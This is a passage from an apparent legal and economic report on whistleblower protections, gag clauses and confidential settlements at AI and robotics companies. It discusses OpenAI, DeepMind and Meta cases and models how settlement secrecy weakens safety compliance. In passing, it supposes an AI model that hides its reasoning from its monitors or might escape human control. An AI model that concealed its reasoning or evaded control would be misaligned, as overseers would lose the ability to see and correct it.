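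In February 2025, the Second Circuit overturned Murray's verdict a second time. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. UBS objected that this let jurors rely on the kind of thing that usually affects dismissals, without finding that it had affected this one, and the court agreed. Judge Michael Park wrote that the report must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal (Insurance Journal, 2025). The court also overturned a $1.77 million award for Murray's legal bills and sent the case back to the trial judge.

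In *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025), Murray's lawyers told the Supreme Court that eight other federal appeal courts used the broader definition. The Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog, so the disagreement among the appeal courts remains.

The Second Circuit's view is easy to defend in principle, since a company should not be liable for a dismissal that the report did nothing to bring about. But an employee rarely has direct evidence of why her manager dismissed her. An engineer with a message linking her report to her dismissal could win under either definition, but one who can show only that she lost her job a week after her report annoyed her manager has a better chance under the broader definition, which California's model jury instruction also uses. On the same evidence, she may have a weaker case in a federal court in New York, which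 is in the Second Circuit.

### Baig v. Meta

Attaullah Baig's lawsuit against Meta, the public company that owns WhatsApp, shows how hard it can be to turn a technical warning into a securities claim. Baig says he was WhatsApp's head of security and discovered serious weaknesses soon after joining in 2021. He alleges that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that account takeovers affected 100,000 users a day. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, he says Meta fired him less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, that he had gone to the SEC. A month before his dismissal, he had also told the company that he had filed a retaliation complaint with OSHA.

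SOX does not protect a warning merely because it concerns users' privacy. So when Baig sued Meta and several of its executives in September 2025, he alleged that the company had also failed to disclose its security problems, as *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) explains.

Meta says Baig's claims are distorted and that several senior engineers independently judged his work to be below its standards. It gave SecurityWeek documents that appear to show that OSHA dismissed his complaint, finding that Meta had not retaliated and that his reports did not meet SOX's requirement of a reasonable belief. Section 11(c) would not have let him sue in federal court after such a dismissal, but SOX did, and the judge did not have to accept OSHA's conclusions.

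The judge, Laurel Beeler, dismissed the case on 23 March 2026 but left Baig free to try again. He had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's rules on disclosing cybersecurity problems, and he had not set out the elements of securities or wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). A further reason, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, was that his security reports did not relate to Meta's internal accounting controls. Hackers can steal users' accounts without affecting the accuracy of a company's financial records.

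After Baig rewrote his complaint, the court accepted by September that he had plausibly described protected reports about breaches of SEC rules, though it cut other parts of the suit (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). His lawyers now had to show from the warnings he gave his managers years earlier that he had been talking about investors as well as users. An engineer can make this much easier to show by naming the misleading statement in her original report.

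To win under SOX, an employee must show that the company knew about the protected report, according to Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Rewards and Protections Wiki*. Meta then turned to this requirement, arguing in October that the fourth version of Baig's complaint still did not show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation had known about his report. It also asked for the case to be ended permanently (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). This is a serious defence in a large company, where the manager who writes a poor review may never have seen a letter to the chief executive.

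On 27 November 2026, the judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face Baig's retaliation claim. She found it plausible that they knew about or suspected his reports that Meta had misled investors about its privacy programme (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*). Baig still has to prove that those reports contributed to his dismissal, and Meta can try to show that it would have fired him for his work anyway.

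## Contracts that restrict what employees may say

An engineer may believe that she has signed away her right to report a safety concern even when the law protects the report. AI companies usually ask new staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, and some have asked departing employees to accept much wider restrictions. Several laws override these contracts where the contracts would block certain reports. But those laws mostly protect reports to officials and managers, so a contract can still deter someone who wants to warn the public.

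### What a company may keep secret

A developer has good reason to protect its model weights. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. Publishing an unrepaired security flaw can help criminals, and a robot maker may reasonably want to keep secret the design of a mechanical hand that took years to develop. Criminal law also protects such secrets. Someone who steals a trade secret for another party's economic benefit, knowing the theft will injure the owner, can go to prison for up to ten years, according to GovInfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

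Most safety warnings don't require much secret information. An engineer can tell a regulator that an emergency stop failed in six of 40 tests without explaining how the motors work. Warnings are harder to give when the secret is itself the source of the danger. If a new kind of model hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it, an employee may struggle to explain the problem without describing the design. She can reasonably give those details to an agency that will keep them confidential, but publishing them in a newspaper would also reveal them to competitors.

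Non-disparagement clauses are harder to justify than confidentiality clauses. A former employee who writes that her old company spends too little on testing may breach one, even if she is right and has revealed nothing confidential. Companies argue that bitter former staff can do unfair damage and that privacy rules make it hard to answer them. But defamation law already covers false statements of fact, so the clause mainly adds a ban on opinions and accurate criticism.

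### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage quoted by Willison. Equity often made up most of the pay OpenAI's staff expected.

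Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement so that he could criticise the company openly. Quartz reported that he lost his equity as a result. OpenAI later said that it had never taken vested equity from anyone.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the day after the Vox article and said he had not known about the provision. Piper's second article, republished by North County Cruisers, made this harder to believe because it reported that Altman had signed the founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity. Those documents gave the company broad power to cancel former employees' shares or stop them from selling. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Yet his signature was on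 a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose her shares.

A signature does not prove that an executive read every clause. But Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to rival Anthropic, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices.

The documents also showed OpenAI pressuring former employees who hesitated to sign. It gave two of them seven days to accept a long and complicated agreement. One asked for two more weeks and received an email warning that not signing "could impact your equity". When another former employee hired a lawyer and still refused, OpenAI threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers, in which a private company lets people sell their shares. That would have let OpenAI truthfully say it had not taken his shares,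 while leaving him unable to sell them.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from their existing promises not to disparage the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. CNBC reported in June 2024 that former employees would be able to sell shares on the same terms as current employees.

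In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any right to a whistleblower reward. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

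Kokotajlo was one of the thirteen people behind *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of 4 June 2024. Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
- Current and former employees should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
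- They should be free to raise concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the most contentious. The signatories accepted that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first and avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily. But until a company had such a process, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public. A company could fairly worry about who would decide whether its process was adequate, since an employee who misjudged this could do irreversible damage. European Union law similarly lets a whistleblower go public if an authority fails to act, but it sets out the conditions in more detail.

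Companies and legislators have since met some of these requests. OpenAI's hotline and the internal channels that SB 53 requires give some employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. In October 2024, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the clause existed. However, no California law gives employees a general right to publish confidential information about a danger, and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026 have renewed the dispute over what employees may say.

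### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

A similar clause became public in Britain two years later. On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind over its growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just resigned, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that the clause made no exception for protected disclosures and that he had formally raised the problem in September without result, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

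British staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October, a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that they no longer restrict criticism of the company after employment ends. New hires still may not disparage the company while they work there, and existing contracts have not changed.

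NDTV reported that staff want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too. The executive's promise gives some protection, because a former employee who relied on it could argue in court that Google must keep it. But she would have to make that argument at her own expense, perhaps years later and against different managers, whereas an amended contract would make it unnecessary.

Google has also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns and its policies against retaliation. Those channels are little help to someone who has already used them and been ignored, as Kirsch says he was. *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026) quotes Kirsch as writing that staff are "scared to speak out about AI safety".

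### What British law overrides

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer "in so far as" it would prevent a protected disclosure. The rest of the term still applies. A worker who reads her contract sees the whole ban and has to work out which part is void.

Under British law, a protected disclosure can cover a wide range of subjects. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that her information tends to show one of several kinds of failure, including a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal or arise in Britain. An engineer in London could therefore report that a robot her company sells in Texas is likely to injure people.

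The law is stricter about disclosures to the press. The worker must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. She must usually also meet one of these conditions:

- She has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or to an official regulator on the government's list.
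- She reasonably believes that her employer would punish her for reporting it to either of them.
- No regulator on the list covers the subject, and she reasonably believes that her employer would hide or destroy the evidence.

An employee does not have to meet these conditions if the failure is exceptionally serious. According to *43J*, a guide from the British whistleblowing charity Protect, section 43J is "not a magic bullet", and legal protection is much harder to get for a disclosure to the media than for an internal one.

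Much of the criticism at DeepMind may fall outside these rules. Liguori said that Google's military work made her ashamed, which is a moral judgement and reveals no particular failure, so Section 43J probably would not stop Google from enforcing the clause against that remark. The section could protect her if she disclosed test results showing that a particular system was likely to endanger civilians, unless the disclosure was itself a crime, as it might be if the results were classified.

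### What American law overrides

American law has no general equivalent of section 43J. Each of the main rules overrides a contract only for disclosures of certain information to certain recipients.

| Law | What it restrains | Whom the employee may tell | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code section 1102.5(a) | An employer's rules and policies | A government agency, a public inquiry, or someone at work with authority over her or the problem | She must suspect a violation of law |
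| Labor Code section 1107.1(a) | A frontier developer's contracts and policies | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at work with the required authority | Only covered employees, for catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 |
| Labor Code section 1107.1(b) | A frontier developer's new contracts | Anyone to whom section 1102.5 protects a report | Only covered employees |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any action to impede a report, including threats to enforce an NDA | SEC staff | Only possible securities violations |
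| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Liability under trade-secret law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court in a sealed filing | She must suspect a violation of law |

California's section 1102.5(a) forbids an employer to make or enforce a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents a protected report, according to the text published by FindLaw, but it does not mention contracts. An employee can argue that a standard form every engineer must sign is a policy, and a court is unlikely to enforce a private promise that defeats a public law. California's SB 53 expressly refers to contracts, which removes the doubt about whether they are included for the employees it covers.

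SB 53 is less clear about people who have left. In the version published by FindLaw, section 1107.1(b) forbids a developer to "enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee" from making a protected report. A company could argue that a researcher stops being a covered employee on her last day, so an exit agreement can legally restrict what she reports afterwards. She could answer that she was still an employee when she signed it, or that the legislature can't have meant to let companies silence people just as they became free to speak. Her argument seems stronger, but an explicit reference to former employees would settle the matter.

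Section 1102.5 also exempts policies that protect trade secrets and an employer's action against someone who breaches their confidentiality. The federal immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) fills part of this gap by preventing a company from suing an employee under trade-secret law for confidentially giving a secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, but it does not excuse breaking into a computer to obtain evidence.

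The federal immunity protects an employee from liability under trade-secret law but does not expressly stop her employer from dismissing her. It also applies only to reports of a suspected violation of law. If an employee covered by SB 53 reports a catastrophic but lawful danger to California's Attorney General, SB 53 protects her job, but the federal immunity may not cover trade secrets in her report. She can reduce the risk of both dismissal and liability by describing the danger first and waiting for the agency to demand the secret documents.

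Employers are supposed to tell employees about the immunity in any contract that restricts the use of confidential information. If a company does not notify an employee, it can still sue her for genuine theft, but it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from her. This penalty is mild, given that the notice might have persuaded her to report.

SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. The rule has applied since 2011, and it exempts only certain agreements about the legal representation of a client. A federal court in New York has rejected an argument that the SEC lacked authority to apply the rule to everyone, the National Law Review noted.

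The SEC can act against a contract even without evidence that it silenced anyone. In 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over an agreement that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without permission, although the SEC knew of no one the agreement had silenced. The SEC can also act against private companies, such as the energy company Monolith Resources, which paid $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements made people give up whistleblower rewards. Employers have settled other cases by changing their agreements and paying penalties, according to the law firm Hinshaw.

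An employee can't enforce the rule herself, because it gives her no right to sue, as LexBlog explains.

### Why "silenced no more" laws seldom help

Legislators began to restrict NDAs after the #MeToo movement exposed how these agreements had hidden sexual abuse. Their laws focused on that abuse, which had many known victims and which every employer already had a duty to prevent.

The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 prevents the enforcement of NDAs and non-disparagement clauses that an employee agreed to before a dispute arose, but only in cases of sexual assault or sexual harassment. It does not protect an engineer who wants to talk about a dangerous model.

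California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, stops employers from using non-disparagement clauses and exit agreements to hide unlawful acts in the workplace. Ifeoma Ozoma, who had accused the technology company Pinterest of discrimination, campaigned for it. The act's main examples are harassment and discrimination, but it also covers other conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. An engineer who has seen her company break the rules on guarding test robots therefore has a good argument that such a contract cannot stop her from telling anyone, including a journalist.

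The Act still does not cover most warnings about the risks that worry AI researchers. Building a model that might escape human control is not itself illegal, and a company could argue that harm to customers does not happen "in the workplace". The Act also lets companies protect trade secrets. Even when the Act overrides the contract, the journalist is not a protected recipient under section 1102.5, so the engineer could still lose her job for speaking to the journalist.

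The Act also addresses pressure to sign quickly by requiring an employer offering an exit agreement to tell the employee that she may consult a lawyer and to give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally include five business days, so this rule alone would not have given its former employees much more time.

Britain is taking a similar course with its Employment Rights Act 2025, which will void agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination. The change is due in 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. The change would not release DeepMind's staff from the clause in their contracts.

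### How an unenforceable clause silences people

A clause can deter people from speaking even if it never reaches a court. Suppose a former researcher holds vested shares worth $2 million and believes there is a 5% chance that her old company could keep them if she criticised it. Her expected loss from speaking is $100,000, before any legal fees. If a lawyer persuades her that the chance is only 1%, her expected loss is still $20,000, and the benefits of her warning would go mostly to other people.

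A DeepMind employee made the same point to The Washington Post, saying that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Google may instead have copied an old form without thinking, but the effect on an employee reading her contract would be much the same.

The best statistical evidence comes from non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor and which courts in California generally refuse to enforce. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, Prescott and Bishara used a survey of more than 11,000 American workers to compare people with and without such clauses, in states that enforce them and states that do not. In both groups of states, workers with a non-compete were less likely to move to a competitor. Many who had turned down a competitor's offer gave the clause as an important reason, even where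 it had no legal force. Those who thought their employer would sue were more likely to have turned down such an offer.

The researchers did not assign the clauses at random. Companies may use them for workers who were likely to stay anyway, which would explain some of the difference. But the reasons workers gave suggest that the clauses had an effect. Prescott and Starr later ran an experiment in which they told workers whether their clauses were enforceable. Those who learned that their clauses were unenforceable gave them less weight when considering a new job.

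Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied speech more directly in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. They compared employer reviews on the website Glassdoor before and after California, Illinois and New Jersey barred companies from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work. Reviews became more negative where the laws were likely to matter most, which suggests that NDAs had been holding back some criticism. This is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of people with and without NDAs, because the law changed for everyone in a state at once.

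Neither study measured safety reports. Leaving an anonymous review is much less risky than accusing a named company of building a dangerous machine. A senior AI researcher can afford better legal advice than most of the workers in the survey, but may also have far more money in shares to lose. According to Piper, most people who left OpenAI gave in to the pressure to sign. Kokotajlo, Liguori and Kirsch show that some people will speak anyway, but there is no way to count those who kept quiet.

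### A sample clause, marked up

Suppose a frontier developer in San Francisco asks a safety researcher to sign an agreement with these five terms:

1. The employee will keep model weights, source code and security measures secret, during and after her employment.
2. She will never make a statement that could harm the company's reputation.
3. She will obtain written consent before contacting any government agency about the company.
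4. She will not reveal that this agreement exists.
5. If she breaches any term, the company may cancel her vested shares.

| Term | Legal position | Wording that would cure it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Secrecy | Mostly valid, but it cannot block protected reports, and federal law allows confidential reports of suspected violations to officials and lawyers | "She may give this information in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law or a serious danger." |
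| 2. Criticism | Void where it blocks a protected report or hides unlawful acts in the workplace; otherwise possibly valid | "She will not make statements about the company that she knows to be false." |
| 3. Consent | Void for any protected report, including one to the SEC | "She may contact any government agency without telling the company." |
| 4. Hidden agreement | Void if it stops her showing the agreement to an agency as part of a protected report | "She may show this agreement to anyone." |
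| 5. Shares | Void as a punishment for a protected report; otherwise a court might reject it as a penalty | "Nothing she says will affect her vested shares or her right to sell them." |

The new wording for the second and fifth terms gives her more freedom to speak than the law requires. A company could meet the legal minimum by keeping its ban on criticism and adding an exception for protected disclosures. She could then write to the Attorney General but would still risk a lawsuit if she told a newspaper that the company was moving too fast.

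Many companies prefer to end the agreement with a single sentence stating that nothing in it limits the employee's rights under applicable law. That may satisfy a judge, but a researcher who doesn't know her rights won't learn them from it. An exception placed beside the restriction, naming the agencies she may contact, would be much more useful to her.

Correcting a restrictive contract works better than explaining employees' rights in a separate policy. In 2017, the hedge fund D. E. Shaw issued a policy telling staff they were free to contact regulators, but it left the restrictive wording in its employment agreements until 2019 and in its exit papers until 2023. The SEC fined the firm $10 million.

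## Confidential settlements and the incentive to follow safety rules

Gruendel's and Kim's lawsuits could both end in confidential settlements. Settling can suit both sides, because the employee gets money without waiting years for a verdict and the company avoids a public trial. The people who work beside the robot or use the chatbot have no say in the agreement, though they may be the ones at risk. A company that expects it can buy an employee's silence may also have less reason to remove the danger.

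### What a settlement can hide

Nearly all confidential settlements keep the amount secret, according to *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Californian law that restricts such settlements. Many also forbid the plaintiff to discuss the facts of the dispute, and some require her to pay a fixed sum for each breach, $750,000 in one case. A settlement can also require the plaintiff to hand over evidence. Two women who settled with the television host Bill O'Reilly had to give him their recordings and diaries. A robotics company could similarly ask an engineer to give up her test videos and incident records.

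Judges rarely see confidential settlements. The parties normally sign a private contract that the court's public file does not mention, so nobody can tell from court records how many safety claims AI and robotics firms have settled.

A settlement generally cannot stop an employee from making a protected report to a government agency, because the laws that override gag terms in employment contracts also apply to settlements. Nor does it remove the company's own duties. For example, a frontier developer that settles with an injured employee must still report a critical safety incident to the state.

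Even so, an agency may not get the evidence it needs. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Why secrecy matters in product liability* reports that the road-safety agency NHTSA found that court orders and confidential settlements had kept people who sued over a Goodyear tyre from giving the agency data from their lawsuits. Journalists had counted at least 41 lawsuits over the tyre. An engineer who settles can still tell an agency what she remembers, but the company can dispute her memory more easily than its own test records.

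Because Gruendel's and Kim's complaints are already public, a settlement now would hide less than one signed before they sued. But outsiders would not learn whether Figure's records support Gruendel's measurements, or what Hendrycks would have said under oath about Kim's warnings.

### Who is left uninformed

When a settlement is confidential, customers may go on using a dangerous product. In 1997, a 19-year-old student named Daniel Van Etten died after the tread came off a Firestone tyre. Firestone settled on condition that the documents stay confidential, and did not recall 6.5 million tyres until three years later. Engstrom and colleagues also list asbestos and General Motors ignition switches among the disputes in which secrecy played a prominent part.

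Later employees can be at risk too. An engineer who takes over a colleague's robot may not know that the colleague was dismissed after reporting a safety problem with it. Investors may also pay too much for the company's shares, although Hostead, Huang and Pinto (2025) noted in *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that little was known about whether weakening NDAs changes the news that reaches investors.

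When a settlement is confidential, other plaintiffs have to find the same evidence again at their own expense. In Daughety and Reinganum's (2002) economic model of a series of claims against one defendant, later plaintiffs cannot infer from the secrecy itself that the defendant is among the guiltiest, because the first plaintiff's demand under confidentiality blurs what they can learn about its culpability.

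### Why secrecy may make a rule cheaper to break

The case against secret settlements depends on the assumption that a company compares the cost of following a safety rule with what it expects to lose by breaking it. Much of that loss depends on outsiders learning about the danger. If a secret settlement makes this less likely, the company expects to lose less by breaking the rule and is more likely to break it.

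The invented company that dismissed Ruth, the engineer who reported a disabled safety switch on a warehouse robot, would have to spend $5 million to make all its robots comply with safety rules. If the danger became public, the company would lose $100 million in sales, repairs and lawsuits. While the robots remain unsafe, there is a 30% chance that someone like Ruth will bring a claim, which the company can settle for $2 million.

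The company faces a 2% chance of exposure if there is no claim or if it settles one secretly. If the claim is open, the chance rises to 50%.

| Expected cost of not complying | Secret settlements | Open settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to claimants | 0.3 × $2m = $0.6m | 0.3 × $2m = $0.6m |
| Exposure after a claim | 0.3 × 2% × $100m = $0.6m | 0.3 × 50% × $100m = $15m |
| Exposure without a claim | 0.7 × 2% × $100m = $1.4m | 0.7 × 2% × $100m = $1.4m |
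| Total | $2.6m | $17m |

The company saves $2.4 million by leaving the robots as they are if settlements are secret, but saves $12 million by making them safe if settlements are open. More claims would not change its choice if settlements are secret, because breaking the rule would cost only $4 million even if a claim were certain.

Many companies do not act as the single, careful calculator that the example assumes. A manager who disables a switch to meet a deadline may never think about a lawsuit that could come two years later, when he may work somewhere else. Openness would do little to deter him, but it would still help the technicians, who could stay away from the robot once they heard about the claim.

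### When the payment itself deters

Companies can reply that a settlement is already a penalty, which is true if the payment is large enough. In the example, a secret settlement of $10 million would raise the expected cost of breaking the rule to $5 million, the same as the cost of compliance. A larger settlement would make compliance cheaper.

Secrecy itself could push the payment that high. Once Ruth has a claim, her silence saves the company $48 million by reducing its expected loss from exposure from $50 million to $2 million. If she obtained half of that saving on top of the original $2 million, she would receive $26 million. The expected cost of breaking the rule would then be $9.8 million, and the company would do better to comply.

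But an employee will seldom get that much. She usually doesn't know what exposure would cost the company, and she may need money soon. Ruth's losses came to $420,000, so an offer of $2 million would look generous. If she demanded a large sum for keeping a danger quiet, the company might accuse her of extortion. Secrecy therefore probably raises some offers, but not by enough to replace the deterrent effect of publicity.

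Some employees want secrecy for their own sake. An engineer looking for work in a small industry may not want future employers to know that she sued her last one. The lawyer Gloria Allred has made a similar argument about victims of sexual harassment, many of whom do not want their families or colleagues to know what happened. If the law banned confidential settlements, some people might never bring a claim.

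Fewer claims would weaken deterrence. With open settlements, the expected cost of breaking the rule is 2 + 50p million dollars, where p is the probability of a claim. This equals the $5 million cost of compliance when p is 6%. If a ban on secrecy discouraged so many employees that p fell below 6%, the company would again save money by leaving its robots unsafe. But p would have to fall by more than four-fifths from its original 30%, so the ban could discourage many claims and still make the robots safer.

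### Secrecy and safety in an economic model

*Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models how secret settlements affect a company's decision to improve a product. The company buys a production technology without knowing how safe it is, sells the product, and learns from customers' complaints how often it causes harm. It then decides whether to keep the technology or pay to replace it.

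When settlements are confidential, new customers cannot see how safe the product has been and have to guess from its price. Injured customers also cannot share evidence, so fewer of them can prove that the product hurt them.

The company keeps its technology if the product's safety, meaning the chance that a customer uses it without harm, is at least

μ − t / (N × L)

Here μ is the average safety of a new technology, t is the cost of replacing the old one, and N is the number of customers. L is the combined loss to the company and the customer from each injury. It equals the sum of the harm and the cost of negotiating a settlement, multiplied by the chance that the customer can prove her case. Secrecy lowers that chance and therefore L, so the company tolerates a more dangerous technology.

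In a hypothetical example, the harm is 100, negotiating costs 40, replacing the technology costs 11 per customer, and a new technology is 90% safe on average. If a quarter of injured customers can prove their cases under secrecy, L is 110 and the company keeps any technology that is at least 80% safe. If three-quarters can prove their cases under openness, L is 130 and the minimum rises to about 81.5%. A company whose technology is 81% safe would therefore keep it under secrecy but replace it under openness.

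That difference is small because the customers in the model know that the company settles in secret, so they pay less or buy less to allow for the risk. The company therefore bears much of the cost of its secrecy. Daughety and Reinganum acknowledge that real customers often don't know a company settles claims this way. A company whose customers suspect nothing would have even less reason to replace a dangerous technology.

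A company with an unusually safe product has to charge more to signal its quality to suspicious customers, who respond to the higher price by buying less often. Secrecy therefore lowers the average safety of the products sold, even if it does not stop anyone from proving a claim.

For this reason, some companies in the model would rather be open, and would pay an outside auditor to prove that they were. Companies prefer secrecy when it is very effective at preventing successful claims, but bystanders are likely to be better off with openness under those same conditions. A bystander, such as a child visiting a house with a robot, did not choose the product and could not demand a lower price for the risk.

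The model is about injured customers and a company with no competitors, not about dismissed engineers. An engineer can discover a fault before the company sells anything, so her silence might do harm earlier than a customer's would. The model does not estimate how large the effect is in practice, but it shows that secrecy can give companies a reason to be less careful even when their customers are fully rational.

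### What happened when California limited secrecy

California's STAND Act, in force since 2019, lets researchers test some of the predictions about openness. Once an employee has filed a claim of sexual harassment, sexual assault or sex discrimination with a court or an agency, the parties can no longer agree to keep the facts secret in a settlement. They can still keep the amount secret, and the claimant can ask for anonymity. A later law extended the rule to other kinds of discrimination. Neither law's settlement rule covers a claim that a company fired an engineer for reporting a safety concern.

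Critics had predicted that defendants would refuse to settle, that victims would not come forward, or that the courts would receive too many new claims. Engstrom and colleagues checked these predictions against more than 250,000 cases filed in Los Angeles. They compared cases covered by the STAND Act with other employment cases, before and after the change.

New filings fell by between 8% and 12%, or about 7 to 11 cases a month. The share of cases lasting at least 18 months rose from 40% to between 41% and 45%. Activity within each case hardly changed. The researchers also interviewed 22 lawyers about the size of settlements, and 15 gave a clear answer. Only one of those 15 thought the loss of secrecy had weakened claimants' bargaining position, and then in perhaps one case in ten.

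If claims against the hypothetical robot company fell by 12%, p would drop from 30% to 26.4%. Breaking the rule would still cost the company $15.2 million, three times as much as complying.

The study has important limits. Its results on the length and intensity of cases are uncertain because cases covered by the Act were already following a somewhat different trend from the others. The pandemic began about halfway through the study period. Some lawyers said that companies still put void secrecy terms into settlements, which may have reduced the law's effect. The researchers measured lawsuits, not whether harassment became less common. Their results weaken the objection that openness would stop people from filing claims or settling, but do not show that openness makes employers behave better.

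A safety case could also turn out differently from a harassment case, because a company may survive the news that it ignored one manager's harassment, but news of a defect in its only product could ruin it. If it could not buy silence, it might therefore fight a safety claim much harder.

Bullock and Hersch (2024), in *The Impact of Banning Confidential Settlements on Discrimination Dispute Resolution*, had less reassuring findings on a similar law in New Mexico. They reported more filings and fewer settlements after the change. More filings would strengthen deterrence, but fewer settlements would leave more employees facing a trial. Engstrom and colleagues object that New Mexico is too small to support firm conclusions, since one data source contained only 17 employment arbitrations from the state in more than four years.

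There is less research on dangerous products. Florida has restricted agreements that conceal public hazards since 1990, and two early studies found no sign that this discouraged settlements, but neither rigorously compared these cases with other kinds. A study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds found that private lawsuits play a substantial part in car recalls, according to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Litigation’s Safety Role; Auto Recalls and Beyond*. The centre, which campaigns for access to the courts, lists confidential settlements among the obstacles to making safety information public. The recall finding supports the idea that lawsuits reveal dangers, but it does not measure how many dangers settlements have hidden.

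### Settling before anyone sues

The STAND Act applies only after an employee has filed a claim, so a company can still pay for her silence before she files. A safety law might copy this gap. Moss (2007), in *Illuminating Secrecy*, predicted that a ban on secrecy would encourage early settlements because no ban could effectively cover deals made before a lawsuit.

Confidential settlements could remove most of a company's incentive to follow safety rules. Suppose the robot company still faces a 30% chance of a claim but settles nine out of ten claims before the employee files. The chance of an open claim is then 3%, and the expected cost of breaking the rule falls from $17 million to about $4 million. The company would again save money by leaving the robots unsafe.

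Early settlement does not always harm safety. An employee who settles quickly can still report the danger to an agency, and the company may repair the fault while it negotiates. But if she signs and says nothing more, there is no public complaint to alert others.

### How Uber's settlement with Richard Jacobs came out

A confidential settlement can also fail to keep information secret. Richard Jacobs had worked in security at the ride-hailing company Uber. On 5 May 2017, his lawyer sent Uber's lawyer Angela Padilla a 37-page letter of allegations, according to the U.S. District Court (2018). Jacobs alleged that a group inside Uber existed to acquire competitors' trade secrets and code. Fortune (2017) reported that his lawyer sent a similar letter to the Justice Department.

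Uber paid Jacobs $4.5 million. In return, he settled his claims, agreed to help Uber investigate them and promised not to disparage the company publicly, according to a later Fortune article (2017). The sum included $1 million in consulting fees for his help with the investigation, according to The Drive's *Uber Lawyer Says Ex-Employee Who Made Spying Allegations Is Trying to Blackmail*. His lawyer received another $3 million, bringing the total to $7.5 million.

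At the time, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was suing Uber for allegedly using stolen trade secrets. Uber had not given Waymo the letter. On 22 November 2017, federal prosecutors told the judge, William Alsup, about Jacobs's allegations. Alsup postponed the trial, which was due to start within days, so that Waymo could investigate.

The payment then became a problem for Uber too. Alsup warned that if the payment was "a payoff to be quiet, the jury is going to hear about it", according to Transport Topics' *Uber’s Well-Paid ‘Whistle Blower’ Slammed by In-House Lawyer*. Padilla called the letter an extortion attempt. She testified that Uber had paid reluctantly, to avoid distraction and the cost of a lawsuit and to protect employees overseas, according to Daily Sabah's *Uber sinks deeper into trade secret theft allegations* (2017).

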